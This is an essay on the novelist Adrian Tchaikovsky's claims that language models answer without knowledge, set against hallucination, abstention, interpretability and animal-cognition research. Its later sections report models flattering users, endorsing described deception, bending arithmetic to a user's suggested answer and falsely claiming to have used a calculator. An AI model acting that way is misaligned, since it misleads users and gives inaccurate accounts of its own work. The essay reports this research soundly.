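# Adrian Tchaikovsky on machine intelligence and whether language models understand

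## What has Tchaikovsky said about today's AI, and how has his view changed?

Adrian Tchaikovsky, the pen name of Adrian Czajkowski, is a British writer of science fiction and fantasy, born in Lincolnshire in 1972. He studied zoology and psychology at the University of Reading. He had hoped psychology would teach him "Magic Secrets of the Human Mind", he told Sutton (2024) in *Human perception of time is one of the biggest limitations of being human*, but it was mostly statistics. Zoology offered only one lecture on insects, his favourite animals, and it was about how people kill them, according to his account in Nautilus' *What We Misunderstand About Robots*. He worked as a legal executive in Leeds and spent about fifteen years trying to get published before his first novel came out in 2008. He won the Arthur C. Clarke Award, a British prize for science fiction, with *Children of Time*.

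Interviewers ask him about artificial intelligence because his novels are full of minds that are not human. Five of them matter here, and SF Encyclopedia's *Tchaikovsky, Adrian* outlines all but the newest:

- *Children of Time* (2015): a project to uplift monkeys, that is, to raise them artificially to human-like intelligence, goes wrong, and spiders get the intelligence instead.
- *Children of Ruin* (2019): another solar system holds a civilisation of uplifted octopuses and, on a second world, alien life.
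- *Children of Memory* (2022): humans, other species and the AI behind the whole series, Avrana Kern, become entangled on a planet that earlier engineers had partly made fit for people.
- *Service Model* (2024): human civilisation has collapsed, and a robot valet crosses the ruins looking for a new employer.
- *Children of Strife* (2026): uplifted mantis shrimps share the book with a clique of appalling planet-builders and with a woman, Alis, whose therapist began, as SFRA Review's *Children of Strife* (2026) explains, as a microbe.

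### What a language model does

Nearly everything Tchaikovsky has said about present-day AI concerns large language models (LLMs), the kind of program that ChatGPT runs on. Developers build an LLM in two stages. In the first, they train the program on a huge amount of text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), to predict each token from the ones before it. Given "The capital of France is", the program assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The training procedure then computes a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the program gave to the actual next token. The penalty is about 0.7 for a probability of 0.5 and about 4.6 for a probability of 0.01, so a confident mistake gets a large penalty. The procedure slightly adjusts the program's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its predictions, to lower the penalty, and repeats this over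 trillions of tokens.

After that stage, the model can continue any text but makes a poor assistant. It may well answer a question with more questions, since lists of questions are common on the internet. So the developers train it further on sample answers, ratings of which answers people prefer, and tasks that a computer can mark, such as sums and code. When somebody asks the finished product a question, the model picks one token according to its probabilities, adds it to the text and runs again on the longer text, until it picks a token that means "stop". It generates a new answer each time, and the answer may differ from one try to the next. This process doesn't include looking up facts, although many products now let the model call a search engine.

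In an interview with Munro (2026), *Interview with Adrian Tchaikovsky (SHROUD)*, Tchaikovsky calls all this "an exercise in probability". That is a fair description of how a model produces words, but it leaves open what the parameters have to contain for the probabilities to be so good. He and his opponents really differ on that question.

### From Eastercon to *Children of Strife*

At Easter 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, Tchaikovsky sat on a panel about animal sapience and alien minds at Eastercon, the British national science fiction convention. That weekend he also gave an interview to the podcaster John Coxon, *Adrian Tchaikovsky Interview April 2023* (2023). A month later he was a guest of Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer of Microsoft, then already a large investor in ChatGPT's maker. Behind the Tech (2023) lists the episode's topics, which include how ChatGPT and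 similar systems would affect the science fiction novel.

The release of *Service Model* in June 2024 led to a round of podcast interviews with Tchaikovsky. On *Skiffy and Fanty*, he discussed robot sentience, the capacity of a machine to have experiences such as pain or pleasure, and what life might be like for a robot without it. He made a much fuller case against real AI products that year on *The Orthogonal Bet*, a podcast from the venture capital firm Lux Capital, where the scientist Samuel Arbesman asked him whether language models had changed his thinking about possible minds.

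Today's AI had mostly annoyed Tchaikovsky. He called it a prediction routine with a great deal of data and computing power behind it, and said that companies were selling it "as something it is not". In his account, researchers had found out how hard it is to make a thing that thinks, and the industry had responded, in his paraphrase, "Let's not, and say that we did." He said fiction had led people to expect somebody like Commander Data, the android in *Star Trek*, who is strong on facts and bad at social feeling, but the real technology was "100% vibes". The only precedent he could think of in science fiction was a computer in William Gibson's novels that makes boxes of objects that people find strange and moving. Even that was a poor match, because he found the output of real AI humdrum.

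He made one exception, for some problem-solving algorithms. He told Arbesman that they find solutions no human would have thought of, and he counted these among the field's more interesting successes.

In 2025 his attention turned to the people who own the technology. The transcript *Adrian Tchaikovsky* (Knych, 2025) records a reading group's conversation with him about *Shroud*, a novel in which corporations run space travel. He told the group that he expected a billionaire to build a company town on Mars, where workers would depend on their employer for oxygen, and that it would be dreadful. The Nautilus interview, from around the same time, contains his best-known line about AI: "Most of what people describe as AI are not AI." He introduced it by saying that his attitude to technology had shifted, which he blamed on the "tech bros" and their global dominance.

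By January 2026 he was applying the argument to books. When Munro brought up reviewers who read only an AI summary of a novel before reviewing it, Tchaikovsky called this "spectacularly pointless". He said that writing and reading are both processes, but the industry is interested only in the product, so the language model cuts out the part that matters. He granted that the systems are very good at "human vibes", but said there is nothing sapient behind them, meaning nothing that reasons at a high level.

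Tchaikovsky's clearest statement of a change of mind came later in 2026, in answer to a question about plot. In Knych (2026), a second transcript titled *Adrian Tchaikovsky*, a reader pointed out that the simulated people of *Children of Memory* were in some sense real, whereas *Children of Strife* repeatedly states that its simulated people are not, and asked whether his view had changed. Tchaikovsky suspected that it had. He said the growth of language models, and the "borderline fraudulent claims" people make about them, had "rather soured" him on that whole area. He added that the newer book also deals with a different question. Alis is searching the simulation for the truth about the past, and it shows her whatever she is hoping to find, much as a chatbot produces what he called "answer-shaped objects".

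Tchaikovsky's description of language models hardly changed between 2024 and 2026. He says they predict, have no thought behind them, and are good at sounding human. His tone has changed, which he attributes to the dominance of a few technology magnates and the claims made for the product. Neither reason concerns what the models did or failed to do, although they changed a great deal over those two years. In the same 2026 talk, he said he would now write a somewhat different version of the scene in *Children of Time* where Kern uploads her mind, because he had since read about how much the rest of the body contributes to thinking. Nothing he has said about language models shows a similar revision on scientific grounds.

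### The forecast

Tchaikovsky has twice predicted that the AI boom will damage real AI. In 2024 he said it would set back "strong AI", research aimed at a machine that really thinks, by 10 to 15 years. He expected investors to discover that they were not getting thinking machines and the bubble to burst, leaving the word AI so "tainted" that serious researchers would need a new vocabulary before anyone would listen to them. Arbesman asked whether he meant that the money would go or that the technology was a dead end. Tchaikovsky thought the technology was a dead end as well, but he expected the tainted name to cause the setback.

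A year later, in Nautilus, Tchaikovsky put the delay at "10 or 20 years" and gave two reasons. He still expected disillusioned people to turn against anything called AI, and he added that money which would have gone to valid projects is going to "that sort of nonsense". The disillusion depends on a future crash, while the diversion of money would already be doing damage during the boom.

History gives the disillusion argument some support. Funders cut AI research sharply in the 1970s and again around 1990, both times after results fell short of promises, and for years afterwards many researchers preferred to call their work machine learning or something else. Researchers call these slumps AI winters. But no new winter had arrived by the end of 2026, when money was still flowing in and the systems were still improving quickly. A crash may still come, and since the forecast covers decades,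 eighteen months is too short a time to prove it wrong.

It is harder to check whether the boom has diverted resources from other approaches. A rise in total funding doesn't show what share those approaches receive, and even with that share, we would still need to know how much they would have received without the boom. Tchaikovsky offers no figures. It is plausible that language models have drawn researchers and computing time away from rival approaches, and also that those approaches have gained from the chips, software and trained people the boom paid for, so the net effect could go either way.

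If language models are a dead end, as Tchaikovsky believes, none of their successes count as progress in "actual AI research", and almost no evidence could count against his forecast. But he gave Arbesman a standard when he praised programs that find what humans would not have thought of and said that we are "direly in need" of them. Systems built on language models now do this in mathematics, where they have proved theorems that people had failed to prove for decades. By that standard, the field has advanced since 2024, and his forecast looks wrong so far. A much narrower forecast might still hold, that projects to build the sort of mind his own account calls for, one with something like a body and drives, will lose out.

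### Three complaints in one

In about four sentences in Nautilus, Tchaikovsky moves from the tech bros to the charge that most AI is not AI, and then to the future of research. Much of his commentary changes subject this quickly. It contains three complaints that need different evidence, and each could be right or wrong independently of the others.

One complaint is about the label "artificial intelligence", which researchers have used since the 1950s for a field that has always included programs nobody takes for minds, such as chess players. A language model is plainly AI in that sense. Tchaikovsky uses the term in the science fiction sense, for a machine that thinks, and his complaint follows from his view that these systems don't. Arbesman raised AI researchers' old grievance that whenever a program does something clever, people decide the task never needed intelligence. Tchaikovsky replied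 that making a thing that thinks had proved far harder than anyone expected. His complaint is strongest when applied to marketing, because customers hear the science fiction meaning and the companies know it. He is suspicious even of "hallucination", the usual word for a false statement that a model presents as fact, on the grounds that only a thing that thinks could hallucinate. That suspicion is only half fair, because researchers were using the word before marketing departments took it up.

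He also says that the systems know nothing. In 2026 he described them as combining "infinite confidence and zero actual knowledge". This is a testable claim about how the programs work, and whether it is true doesn't depend on what they are called or who owns them.

Tchaikovsky's complaint about ownership has grown the most. In Knych's 2026 transcript he says that an unprecedentedly small number of people now hold an unprecedented amount of power, and that they got it by being the worst sort of people. He admits that the planet-builders of *Children of Strife*, who receive an astonishing gift and ruin it, are not subtle commentary. But this worry applies even more if the machines are capable, because then the magnates own something that works. Tchaikovsky partly acknowledges this when he talks about *Service Model*. He told Nautilus that society in that novel did not fall because the robots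 were there, and that what counts is what people do with the technology. A reader could agree with all of this and still think he is wrong about what language models know.

Two other science fiction writers who have written sympathetic machines share his irritation but emphasise different things. Martha Wells, who created the security robot Murderbot, is closer to him in her view of the label "AI". In Scientific American's *We're Light-Years Away from True Artificial Intelligence, Says Murderbot Author Martha Wells*, she calls it "a marketing tool" and accuses companies of exploiting anthropomorphism, the habit of reading human feelings and motives into things. Ted Chiang focuses on power, and told Charlie Jane Anders (2026), in *A.I. Stories in the Age of AI Hype*, that he can easily see how AI helps capital against labour but finds it very hard to see how it could help labour.

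## Why does he say that language models answer without knowing anything?

Tchaikovsky made the charge of "infinite confidence and zero actual knowledge" in an answer about a novel, and his whole argument takes only a few sentences in Knych's 2026 transcript. He says developers build a language model to return "answer-shaped objects in response to question-shaped objects". He doesn't define the phrase, but presumably an answer-shaped object has the grammar, tone and detail of an answer, with no guarantee that it is true. So the model returns one even when the question has no answer or the model is uncertain, and its output doesn't show the uncertainty.

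He is making separate claims about guessing, admitting doubt and knowledge. One can be true without the others, since a person can bluff despite being well informed or be honest about knowing little. The novel adds the claim that the machine shapes its answers to please whoever is asking.

### The machine on Imir

The same alien machine appears in *Children of Memory* and *Children of Strife*. In the earlier book, explorers reach the planet Imir and find what looks like a failing farm colony. One of them, Miranda, goes to live there and grows close to a girl called Liff. Liff's memories make no sense, because the captain she remembers as her grandfather died generations before. The colony turns out to be a simulation run by the machine, which is under the ground. The shuttle that should have founded the colony crashed on its first descent, and the machine extrapolated the colony's history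 from the people on board. The explorers still seriously debate whether they have a duty to rescue the colonists, and two of them conclude that the machine itself has become sentient. By then the reader has spent most of the novel with Liff and is ready to count her as real.

Alis goes into the same machine to do research. She and three colleagues believe that a layer beneath the colony preserves the people who terraformed the planet, and that another beneath it preserves the machine's makers. They find layer after layer, including societies that Tchaikovsky says could not possibly exist. According to the chapter notes on Reboil, a reader's wiki, the team eventually realises that the machine learns what its visitors expect and adjusts "sycophantically" to suit them. By then Alis has spent more than a human lifetime inside, and Jelic (2026) writes in *Review of Children of Strife* that Alis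 was only exploring her own scenarios. Tchaikovsky wonders aloud whether her colleagues existed at all.

She comes out of the experience unable to see other people as real, and she injures many of them. Later, when a mantis shrimp caves in her chest, she asks to be allowed to die so that the next loop of the simulation can start sooner. Near the end of the book, the tyrants who have ruled another planet as gods must choose between annihilation and exile to the machine on Imir, where each can be god of a private universe. Three of them choose exile at first, according to SuperSummary's study guide, though one later gives up simulated immortality for a human body.

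When asked why the second book is so much colder about simulated people, Tchaikovsky blamed the claims made for language models, as the previous section described. He also said that the books differ over what is "real" and what is "true". The colony in *Children of Memory* was never true, because no such settlers lived, but that doesn't settle whether Liff has an inner life. Alis needs to know what happened in the past, and a simulated person would be useless as a witness to it, even with a rich inner life. The two novels are therefore compatible, and Tchaikovsky has not retracted the first one's view of simulated people.

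The comparison with chatbots is looser than it looks. He says the simulation knows what Alis wants to find and does not want to disappoint her. To flatter her like that, it has to know a good deal about her, whereas the chatbot he compares it to knows nothing.

### An octopus on the telegraph cable

The closest scholarly parallel to his argument is the octopus thought experiment in *Climbing towards NLU*, a 2020 paper by the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. He has not named it as a source, though his novel *Children of Ruin* also features intelligent octopuses. In the experiment, two English speakers stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen anything on land, but it is superb at spotting patterns, and in time it can predict how one islander will reply to the other.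 Then it cuts the cable and starts to reply in that islander's place.

Small talk goes well. When the other islander describes a home-made coconut catapult, the octopus can reply with something like "Cool idea, great job!" without being found out. Then a bear attacks, and the islander asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus has no idea what a bear or a stick is, so it can't help. Bender and Koller define meaning as the link between an expression and what a speaker intends to convey by it, which is usually something outside language. The cable carries only the expressions, and they conclude that a system trained only on expressions can't learn the link.

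The bear example works less well as a test now than it did at the time. Bender and Koller gave a similar plea for help to GPT-2, a language model of the time, and got useless replies, but a current chatbot gives serviceable advice. Their defenders can fairly answer that the internet is full of advice about bears, and that an octopus that had read it all would also pass without ever having met one. But then a system's lack of understanding need not show in anything it writes, and the argument rests on the definition of meaning.

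The argument is also limited, because Bender and Koller allow that a system could learn meaning if its training included something besides text that bears on what speakers intend. Developers now train models on images and on the results of running programs, and it is unclear how much of the argument still applies to such models. In any case, it doesn't support the part of Tchaikovsky's claim about confidence, because if the islander often replied "no idea", the octopus would learn to send that too.

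### Why a model guesses

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the best explanation of the guessing. Three of its four authors worked at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Kalai and his colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a strong model, for his birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

The problem begins in the first stage of training, when the model learns to predict text, and it would arise even if that text contained no errors. No pattern connects a person's name with a birthday, so a model can't work out a birthday that wasn't in its training text. But it has learned that "was born on" is followed by a date, so it produces one.

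Kalai and colleagues turn this into a bound. Any language model can be used as a classifier that labels a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above some cutoff, and false otherwise. They prove that the model's own rate of false statements is at least about twice this classifier's error rate on a test set of half valid statements and half random errors, provided the model's probabilities are reasonably in line with its training text. For birthdays the model has never seen, the classifier can do little better than guess, so its error rate is near 50% and the bound is near 100%.

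They can also estimate how many such gaps there are, using an idea of Alan Turing's. In a large sample, the share of items that appear exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model that has completed only the first stage of training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Capital cities appear often, and models rarely get them wrong.

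Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", and to some extent it does. But most tests of language models give a point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. If a model has a 20% chance of being right, a guess earns 0.2 points on average, and admitting ignorance earns 0. Guessing would still score higher on average if the chance were only 1%.

Suppose a wrong answer loses 3 points. The same guess then earns 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 3 = −2.2 points on average, so the model does better to abstain. If the chance of being right is *p*, a guess earns *p* − 3(1 − *p*) = 4*p* − 3 points on average, which is above zero only if *p* is above 75%. Of ten prominent tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave only partial credit. Developers choose between versions of a model partly by their scores on tests like these, so they tend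 to end up with the version that guesses.

Tchaikovsky is right, then, that the way models are built favours answering over not answering. But "programmed" is the wrong word, because nobody wrote a rule against admitting ignorance, and the preference depends on a marking scheme that people could change. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* concludes that hallucinations are not inevitable, since a model can decline to answer. The arithmetic supports that conclusion, although OpenAI has an obvious interest in it.

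### Whether a model can tell that it doesn't know

Some models already decline quite often. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the published version of the research, reports a trial of four leading models from late 2025 on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The team also tried a check in which the model answers twice, independently, then judges whether the answers agree and abstains if they don't. The percentages below are calculated from the reported average scores, with and without a penalty for errors, and may be off by a point or so because of rounding.

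| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right, with check | Wrong, with check | Declined, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 1 | 61 | 9 | 30 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 7 | 42 | 14 | 44 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 4 | 36 | 15 | 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 33 | 34 | 20 | 46 |

SimpleQA uses questions chosen to be hard for models, so error rates in ordinary use should be lower. The table also isn't a fair comparison between companies, because the team ran each model on its default settings. But it does bear on Tchaikovsky's claim that a model won't tell you when it isn't sure. That was very nearly true of Gemini 3 Pro on these questions, but Claude Opus 4.5 declined to answer a third of them.

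The check cut Gemini's wrong answers from 28% to 9%, using only the model itself. Like the three birthdays, two answers that disagree are a sign of ignorance, and the model could use that sign when prompted to check. When it answered only once, it gave little hint of doubt.

Telling the models about the stakes helped less. When the questions stated a reward for abstaining, the models abstained more as the reward rose, but not enough. Under terms equivalent to losing 3 points for an error, all four scored below zero when they answered without the check, which is worse than if they had declined every question. The models were overconfident, though "infinite confidence" is too strong a description.

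In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, studied what happens inside Claude 3.5 Haiku when it declines to answer. They traced its features, which are patterns of internal activity that respond to particular concepts. They asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, a question about a name unfamiliar to the model. It gave pickleball when it was merely continuing a piece of text, but when answering as an assistant it apologised and said that it couldn't find a record of him.

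The researchers found "can't answer" features that seem to be on by default whenever somebody asks the assistant a question. A familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, activates "known answer" features that suppress them, and the model answers "Basketball". To test this, the team turned up the "known answer" features for Batkin, and the model named a sport, apparently at random.

The mechanism also explains a typical mistake. Asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous one that he didn't write. His name was familiar enough to weaken the "can't answer" features, even though the model didn't have the fact. So the model did have something that separates what it knows from what it doesn't, but recognition of the name partly substituted for knowledge of the answer. People make the same mistake when a question feels easy because the subject is familiar.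 The tracing is also incomplete. The team had to adjust the features unusually strongly to get these effects, and turning up the "unknown name" features wasn't enough to make the model refuse the question about Jordan.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* describes a related experiment on whether models can report on their own internal states. Researchers inserted the internal pattern for a known concept into a model and asked whether it noticed anything. In some circumstances, models did notice and named the concept correctly. This falls far short of reliable self-knowledge, but it counts against the idea that a model's reports about itself must always be empty.

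### Answers that people like

Alis's simulation gives her what she hopes for, and research has found a similar tendency in language models. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues compared 11 models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. In the team's experiments, participants rated the flattering replies as better and trusted them more. Developers train models partly on which replies people prefer, so this preference can make models more flattering.

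The Anthropic team found a model doing something even closer to what the simulation does to Alis. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and added that the user had worked it out by hand and got 4. The model can't calculate that cosine on its own. It divided 4 by 5, reported 0.8 as the cosine, and so arrived at the user's answer. When the researchers suggested a different answer, the model changed its working to match. They then ran the same test with the square root of 0.64, which the model can calculate, and the suggestion made no difference to the result. In this small sample, the user's suggestion determined the answer only when the model couldn't calculate it.

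That may be why long conversations about unanswerable questions go wrong. *So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT*, a forum post about people who come to believe that a chatbot is conscious, quotes a user who went through a psychotic episode. The user had been playing with the idea that the system was conscious: "I was asking leading questions, and it kept giving back leading responses." Alis discovers the same thing about her layers. One case can't show how common this is or what else contributed to the episode. But unlike Alis, a chatbot's user can check its answers against the outside world, at least when the question can be settled that way.

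### Real knowledge and made-up working

Tchaikovsky's boldest claim, that language models have "zero actual knowledge", is false if taken literally, since Gemini 3 Pro answered 71% of those awkward factual questions correctly. He could reply that a right answer may be only a remembered string of words. That reply is harder to make about a medical case that the Anthropic team gave Claude 3.5 Haiku. A woman 30 weeks pregnant has pain in the upper right of her abdomen, a headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly abnormal liver tests. The model was asked which one further symptom the doctor should ask about, and it answered disturbed vision, a warning sign of pre-eclampsia, which is a dangerous complication of pregnancy.

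Nobody had mentioned pre-eclampsia, but features for it were active inside the model, mainly because of the pregnancy and the blood pressure. Features for gallbladder and bile duct disease, a rival diagnosis, were active too. When the researchers suppressed the pre-eclampsia features, the model suggested asking about poor appetite instead, which fits the other diagnosis. If understanding means having knowledge that guides what one says, with or without feeling, this is a small piece of it. But this is a single case, and with another patient, a breathless man with swollen ankles, the researchers couldn't tell whether the model was weighing one diagnosis against another.

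The mathematical proofs mentioned in the previous section also count against his claim, because a system can't copy a proof that nobody has found. Tchaikovsky could say they fall under his exception for problem-solving programs, but the exception would then include the language models he was criticizing. The octopus example would support him better, because the octopus might master mathematics without knowing what a bear is.

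Some of what models write is still an answer-shaped object in Tchaikovsky's sense. For example, when the Anthropic team asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the cosine of 23,423 without suggesting an answer, it claimed to have used a calculator. It had no calculator, and the researchers found no sign of a real calculation inside it, although their method could have missed one. The same model did calculate the square root of 0.64, and it described its steps in much the same way. Someone who saw only the two replies would have had to check the answers to learn which one was based on knowledge.

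## What does he think a mind is, and why do spiders and crows qualify?

Tchaikovsky's account of the mind starts with the body. In Nautilus he said that much of what drives people comes from the gut and from organs whose hormones "tell us what to feel about things", and that those feelings motivate thought. He added that scientists used to treat emotion as separate from cognition, but that this distinction has largely broken down. He said that when people think about artificial intelligence, however, they go back 20 or 30 years to the idea of a cold intellect that only calculates. His view is a version of embodied cognition, which holds that thinking depends on the whole body and its interactions with the world, not just the brain.

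### The brain in a jar

Older science fiction often featured a brain kept alive in a jar, and Tchaikovsky thinks the idea survives in stories about uploading a mind to a computer. In the 2026 talk *Adrian Tchaikovsky*, he said that copying only the brain's electrochemical signals would probably produce something, but it wouldn't be a self.

His most famous character is this kind of upload. Avrana Kern, the scientist whose uplift project goes wrong in *Children of Time*, copies her mind into her satellite's computer, and over thousands of years the copy and the machine merge. He would now write the upload scene differently, because he had only begun to learn about research on how the body's microbes affect thinking when he wrote the book.

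He still finds uploading conceivable, provided the computer simulates the other parts of the person too. Some years earlier he had taken part in a project that brought novelists and scientists together, and the scientists split about evenly on whether uploading would ever work.

There is good evidence that the body influences the mind. In 2004, Nobuyuki Sudo and colleagues reported that mice raised without gut microbes released more stress hormone than ordinary mice when restrained. But this doesn't show that thinking requires a gut. People with injuries high in the spinal cord lose most of the feeling from their bodies and remain recognisably themselves, although hormones and some nerves still connect body and brain.

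Tchaikovsky's concession about uploading matters more for the argument about machines. If a simulated gut would do, then a mind depends on what its parts do and doesn't require living tissue. He is also willing to treat a computer copy as a person. Asked when a copy of Kern becomes a person, he said it is a new one as soon as it loses contact with the original, even if the two are identical at first. They then diverge, because everything that happens to a person changes them.

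### Where intelligence pays

If a mind depends on more than the brain, a small brain is less of an obstacle to having one. Tchaikovsky points out that jumping spiders and mantis shrimps behave in very complex ways with very small brains, and that crows seem to get more out of each gram of brain than people do. His point about crows is well supported. Seweryn Olkowicz and colleagues (2016), in *Birds have primate-like numbers of neurons in the forebrain*, counted brain cells in 28 species and found that parrots and songbirds (the group that includes crows) have on average about twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same weight. Tchaikovsky also suggests that a better-organised human brain might have managed at half the size, but this is a guess.

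He doesn't think evolution tends towards intelligence. A brain uses a lot of energy, and an animal that survives on quick reflexes gains nothing by stopping to think. For a novel, he looks for a species to uplift that would benefit from being cleverer, and he usually finds it in the middle of the food chain, where an animal has to hunt and also avoid being eaten. *Portia*, a genus of jumping spiders that eat other spiders, has to do both at once because its prey can easily kill it. The virus that uplifts the spiders in *Children of Time* also infects a tarantula, which gets bigger but hardly any smarter.

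Mantis shrimps are complex because they have to deal with their neighbours. They are bad-tempered and can kill one another, but good burrows are scarce, so they have to live packed together. In his interview with Munro, Tchaikovsky says that they recognise individuals, fight by elaborate rituals and can even lie. For instance, a mantis shrimp that has just moulted is too soft to fight but may still threaten a rival.

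This is a theory of when intelligence evolves, not of which animals can feel. A mantis shrimp could judge its neighbours well without experiencing anything, and a very stupid animal could still feel pain.

### Senses first

To write a non-human mind, Tchaikovsky starts with the creature's sensorium, the full set of its senses, and then asks what it cares about. Those priorities may come from evolution, a society, or an owner, as with Rex, the engineered dog in *Dogs of War*, who is devoted to his master. Tchaikovsky then plays the creature as he would a character in a role-playing game, and doesn't let it understand more than it could. He described this method in *Adrian Tchaikovsky*, a 2025 conversation about *Shroud*.

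In *Shroud*, much follows from the first step. No light reaches the surface of the novel's moon, so nothing there has evolved eyes, and the animals sense and signal with bursts of electromagnetic radiation. The main alien thinks better the more of its bodies are in contact. A single body manages a stream of single-syllable words, while a large gathering is a genius, so for each scene Tchaikovsky had to work out how many bodies were present and how well they could reason.

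In *Children of Time* the method produces spiders that talk through vibrations, build in silk and use ant colonies as computers. But they face epidemics, shortages and political factions, as people do. He told Arbesman, in the conversation Lux Capital published, that he gave them familiar problems deliberately. Readers know how humans reacted to these problems and can watch a creature with different senses and tools try to solve them.

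A well-known philosophical argument seems to rule this project out. In *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (1974), Thomas Nagel proposed that a creature is conscious if there is something it is like to be that creature. A bat finds its way by sonar, which resembles no human sense. Nagel argued that if he imagined having webbed arms and hanging upside down in an attic, he would learn only what it would be like for him to behave like a bat, not what it is like for the bat.

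Tchaikovsky replies, "that's what imagination is for". He accepts that we can never know, but says we can still form "a logically sound working hypothesis" about a bat or a spider. He and Nagel disagree less than it sounds, because Nagel allowed that we can describe a bat's experience in outline, as a kind of forward perception in three dimensions, along with some version of pain and hunger. The sensorium method carefully fills in that outline. It can get the structure right, such as which differences the animal can detect and which ones matter to it, without answering Nagel's question.

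The method also assumes that its subject has an inner life. A novelist could work out what a thermostat senses and prioritizes, and the result would seem to describe an inner life because it was written in the first person. Tchaikovsky acknowledges a related weakness. He told Munro that he is a human writing for humans, so "it bleeds in", and that each attempt at a truly alien mind may only get halfway there.

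### What real *Portia* spiders can do

Tchaikovsky says research by Fiona Cross, a biologist who studies *Portia*, prompted *Children of Time*. Two of the best experiments came out after the novel. In *The execution of planned detours by spider-eating predators* (2016), Cross and her colleague Robert Jackson tested 15 species of spider-eating jumping spider. Each spider started on top of a tower, from which it could see two boxes, one with prey and one without. The boxes were too far away to jump to, and the platform below stood in water, which these spiders avoid. Two roundabout walkways led off the platform, one towards each box. After climbing down, the spider could no longer see the prey, and sometimes it had to walk past the wrong walkway to reach the right one. All 15 species chose the right walkway significantly more often than the wrong one.

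In *Representation of different exact numbers of prey by a spider-eating predator* (2017), Cross and Jackson tested whether *Portia africana* spiders respond to changes in the number of prey. Each spider saw some prey, made a detour during which it couldn't see them, and then saw prey again. On some trials the researchers changed the number during the detour. The spiders usually behaved differently when the number changed, in either direction, between one and two, three or four, or between two and three, four or six. A change between three and four, or between three and six, made no significant difference. Neither did a change in the size or arrangement of the prey when the number stayed the same. The spiders seem to have categories for one, two and many.

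The last control matters because a spider might have been reacting to the total amount of prey in view. People have made this sort of mistake before. Asterisk's *Are We Smart Enough to Know How Smart AIs Are?* describes Clever Hans, a horse that convinced both his owner and the crowds that he could do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. He was actually reading the questioner's face and posture.

Cross and Jackson's results are evidence that the spider keeps some record of prey it can't see and uses that record to decide where to go, which is a modest form of understanding. But Zakharova (2024), in *Can seeing like a spider change policy and the future of AI?*, describes a continuing dispute over whether *Portia*'s behaviour shows intelligence or an elaborate hardwired mechanism. She compares it to the dispute over language models, where people also agree on what a system did but disagree about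 what that shows.

Whether the spider feels anything is a separate question, and its taking a detour is little evidence either way. British law doesn't treat spiders as sentient. Zakharova explains that the Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 extended recognition to octopuses and their relatives, and to decapods such as crabs and lobsters. Mantis shrimps aren't decapods, so the Act covers only one of the three invertebrate heroes in Tchaikovsky's series, the octopus.

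### The crows that say no

In *Children of Memory*, the crows have the skills of a thinking creature but deny that they have minds. They come from a planet where the birds live in bonded pairs that divide the work of thinking. Of the two on the explorers' ship, Gothi records everything and Gethli finds the patterns, according to SciFi Mind's *Children of Memory by Adrian Tchaikovsky for #SciFiMonth*. Neither can do much alone, but together they solve problems, make jokes and argue capably.

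Trust Unlocked's *Thought and Memory Without a Thinker* quotes a scene in which Kern, herself an uploaded mind, demands to know whether the birds are sentient. They answer with riddles and Shakespeare, and say that sentience is an illusion that any sufficiently complex set of neural interactions produces. They argue that either everything complex enough has it or nothing does, and they lean towards nothing: "We know we don't think, so why should anything else?" When Kern complains that they are denying their sentience by quoting references, one of them calls this "an adequate summation".

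Kara.Reviews' *Review of Children of Memory* adds that the crows apply the same reasoning to humans, who they think are also just running algorithms. The novel doesn't settle who is right. But the birds go from denying that they are sentient to denying that they think, and the second denial is much less convincing. They could be right that they feel nothing, but they plainly have knowledge and use it, so they understand a good deal in the sense that matters for language models.

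Kara.Reviews compares the crows to ChatGPT, and a LiveJournal *Book Review* describes them as debating whether they are "merely stochastic parrots", a phrase critics use for language models. The novel came out six days before ChatGPT, so it can't be a response to it, though earlier language models were already well known. In 2026, Tchaikovsky himself compared chatbots to the simulation on Imir rather than to the crows. According to Trust Unlocked, he only teases when asked whether the crows are sentient.

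### Why trust a spider and not a chatbot?

In the 2026 talk, Tchaikovsky said that spiders and mantis shrimps "certainly appear to have an internality", meaning an inner life, "from the way they behave". He admitted that nobody can be sure of it and that he was judging "from outward show". A chatbot's outward show is much more convincing, at least to humans, but he says there is no thought behind it at all.

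Tchaikovsky cares about what counts as a mind. The podcast Sentientism, on its page *Adrian Tchaikovsky*, says he extends moral concern to all sentient beings in principle, though "not yet in practice".

He gave one reason for the difference in 2024, when he told Arbesman that language models lack a basic logical coherence that "we can observe quite deeply into the animal kingdom". His example was a model that can say who somebody's parent is but can't work out that this person must have a child. *The Reversal Curse* (Lukas Berglund and colleagues, 2023) documented this kind of failure in GPT-4, which could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. But GPT-4 was failing to recall facts from training, and a model can usually reverse the same fact when the question includes it. A system that proves new theorems also has more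 logical coherence than any spider. And his reason concerns understanding, not feeling, since a creature can reason poorly and still have feelings.

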